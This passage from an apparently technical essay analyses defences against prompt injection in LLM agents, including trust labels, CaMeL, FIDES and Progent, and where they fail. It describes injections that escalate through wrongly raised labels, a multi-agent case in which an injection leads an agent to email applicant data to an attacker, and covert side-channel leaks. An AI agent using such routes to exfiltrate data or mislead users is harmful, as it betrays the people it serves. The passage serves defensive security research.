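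A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. The text may still be harmful, the signer may not have written or understood it, and a model may not treat it as its label requires. Peh concedes that the method authenticates text but leaves interpretation to the model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) similarly notes that an attacker can misuse a file-deletion tool even when the tool is genuine and signed.

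### Wrong labels and hidden channels

Every decision above depends on the original label. Most systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, so if the treasurer pastes a hostile email into the chat, its text gains the treasurer's authority. Narisetty and colleagues credit Willison with this objection. They also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled content as trusted, although a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted.

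Software can also wrongly raise a document's trust label. Costa and colleagues mention that an operator might mark a document as trusted after an injection detector has cleared it. Any injection the detector missed would then have more authority than before the check.

Labels can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the applicant database passed safely through two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as a user's instruction and also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can request, every hierarchy of two or more such agents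 has this gap if any tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents by separate routes. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with the separate routes. An operator who saw only the 0.2 percent figure could easily have missed the gap. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate routes, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

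An agent can leak information without sending any forbidden message. If it books a large room when a confidential list has more than ten names and a small one otherwise, anyone who can see the booking learns something about the list. FIDES controls only direct flows of data, because preventing indirect ones would rule out almost every visible action after the agent has read something confidential. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which uses an error the attacker triggers.

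A monitor at the tools also does not stop false text from reaching the user. An injected email can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, and the treasurer may then make a bad payment by hand.

### Where a structural check still helps

A structural check adds little protection for the payment when a rule based on accurate origin labels is already in place. In CaMeL, the planning model never receives the email, so a forged marker in the email cannot start a false message in that model's input. The marker may still mislead the quarantined model, but the monitor already treats that model's output as untrusted. Stopping the agent at every marker would add false alarms without making the payment any safer.

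The check helps more when a model reads the outside text and the monitor does not control the result. It can keep forged markers from distorting a summary. In Progent, both the agent and the model that writes the rules read tool results, so the check can remove one cause of bad proposals that a tired user might approve. None of these trials ran the same system with and without a structural check, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

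A structural check can also expose some labelling errors. If a message typed by the treasurer contains a reserved token or several role prefixes, the treasurer has probably pasted part of it from somewhere else. The software can then lower the label to untrusted instead of stopping the model, but it should never use the check to raise a label. The treasurer still gets an answer about the text, but the text can no longer trigger a payment without approval, so a false alarm requires one extra confirmation.
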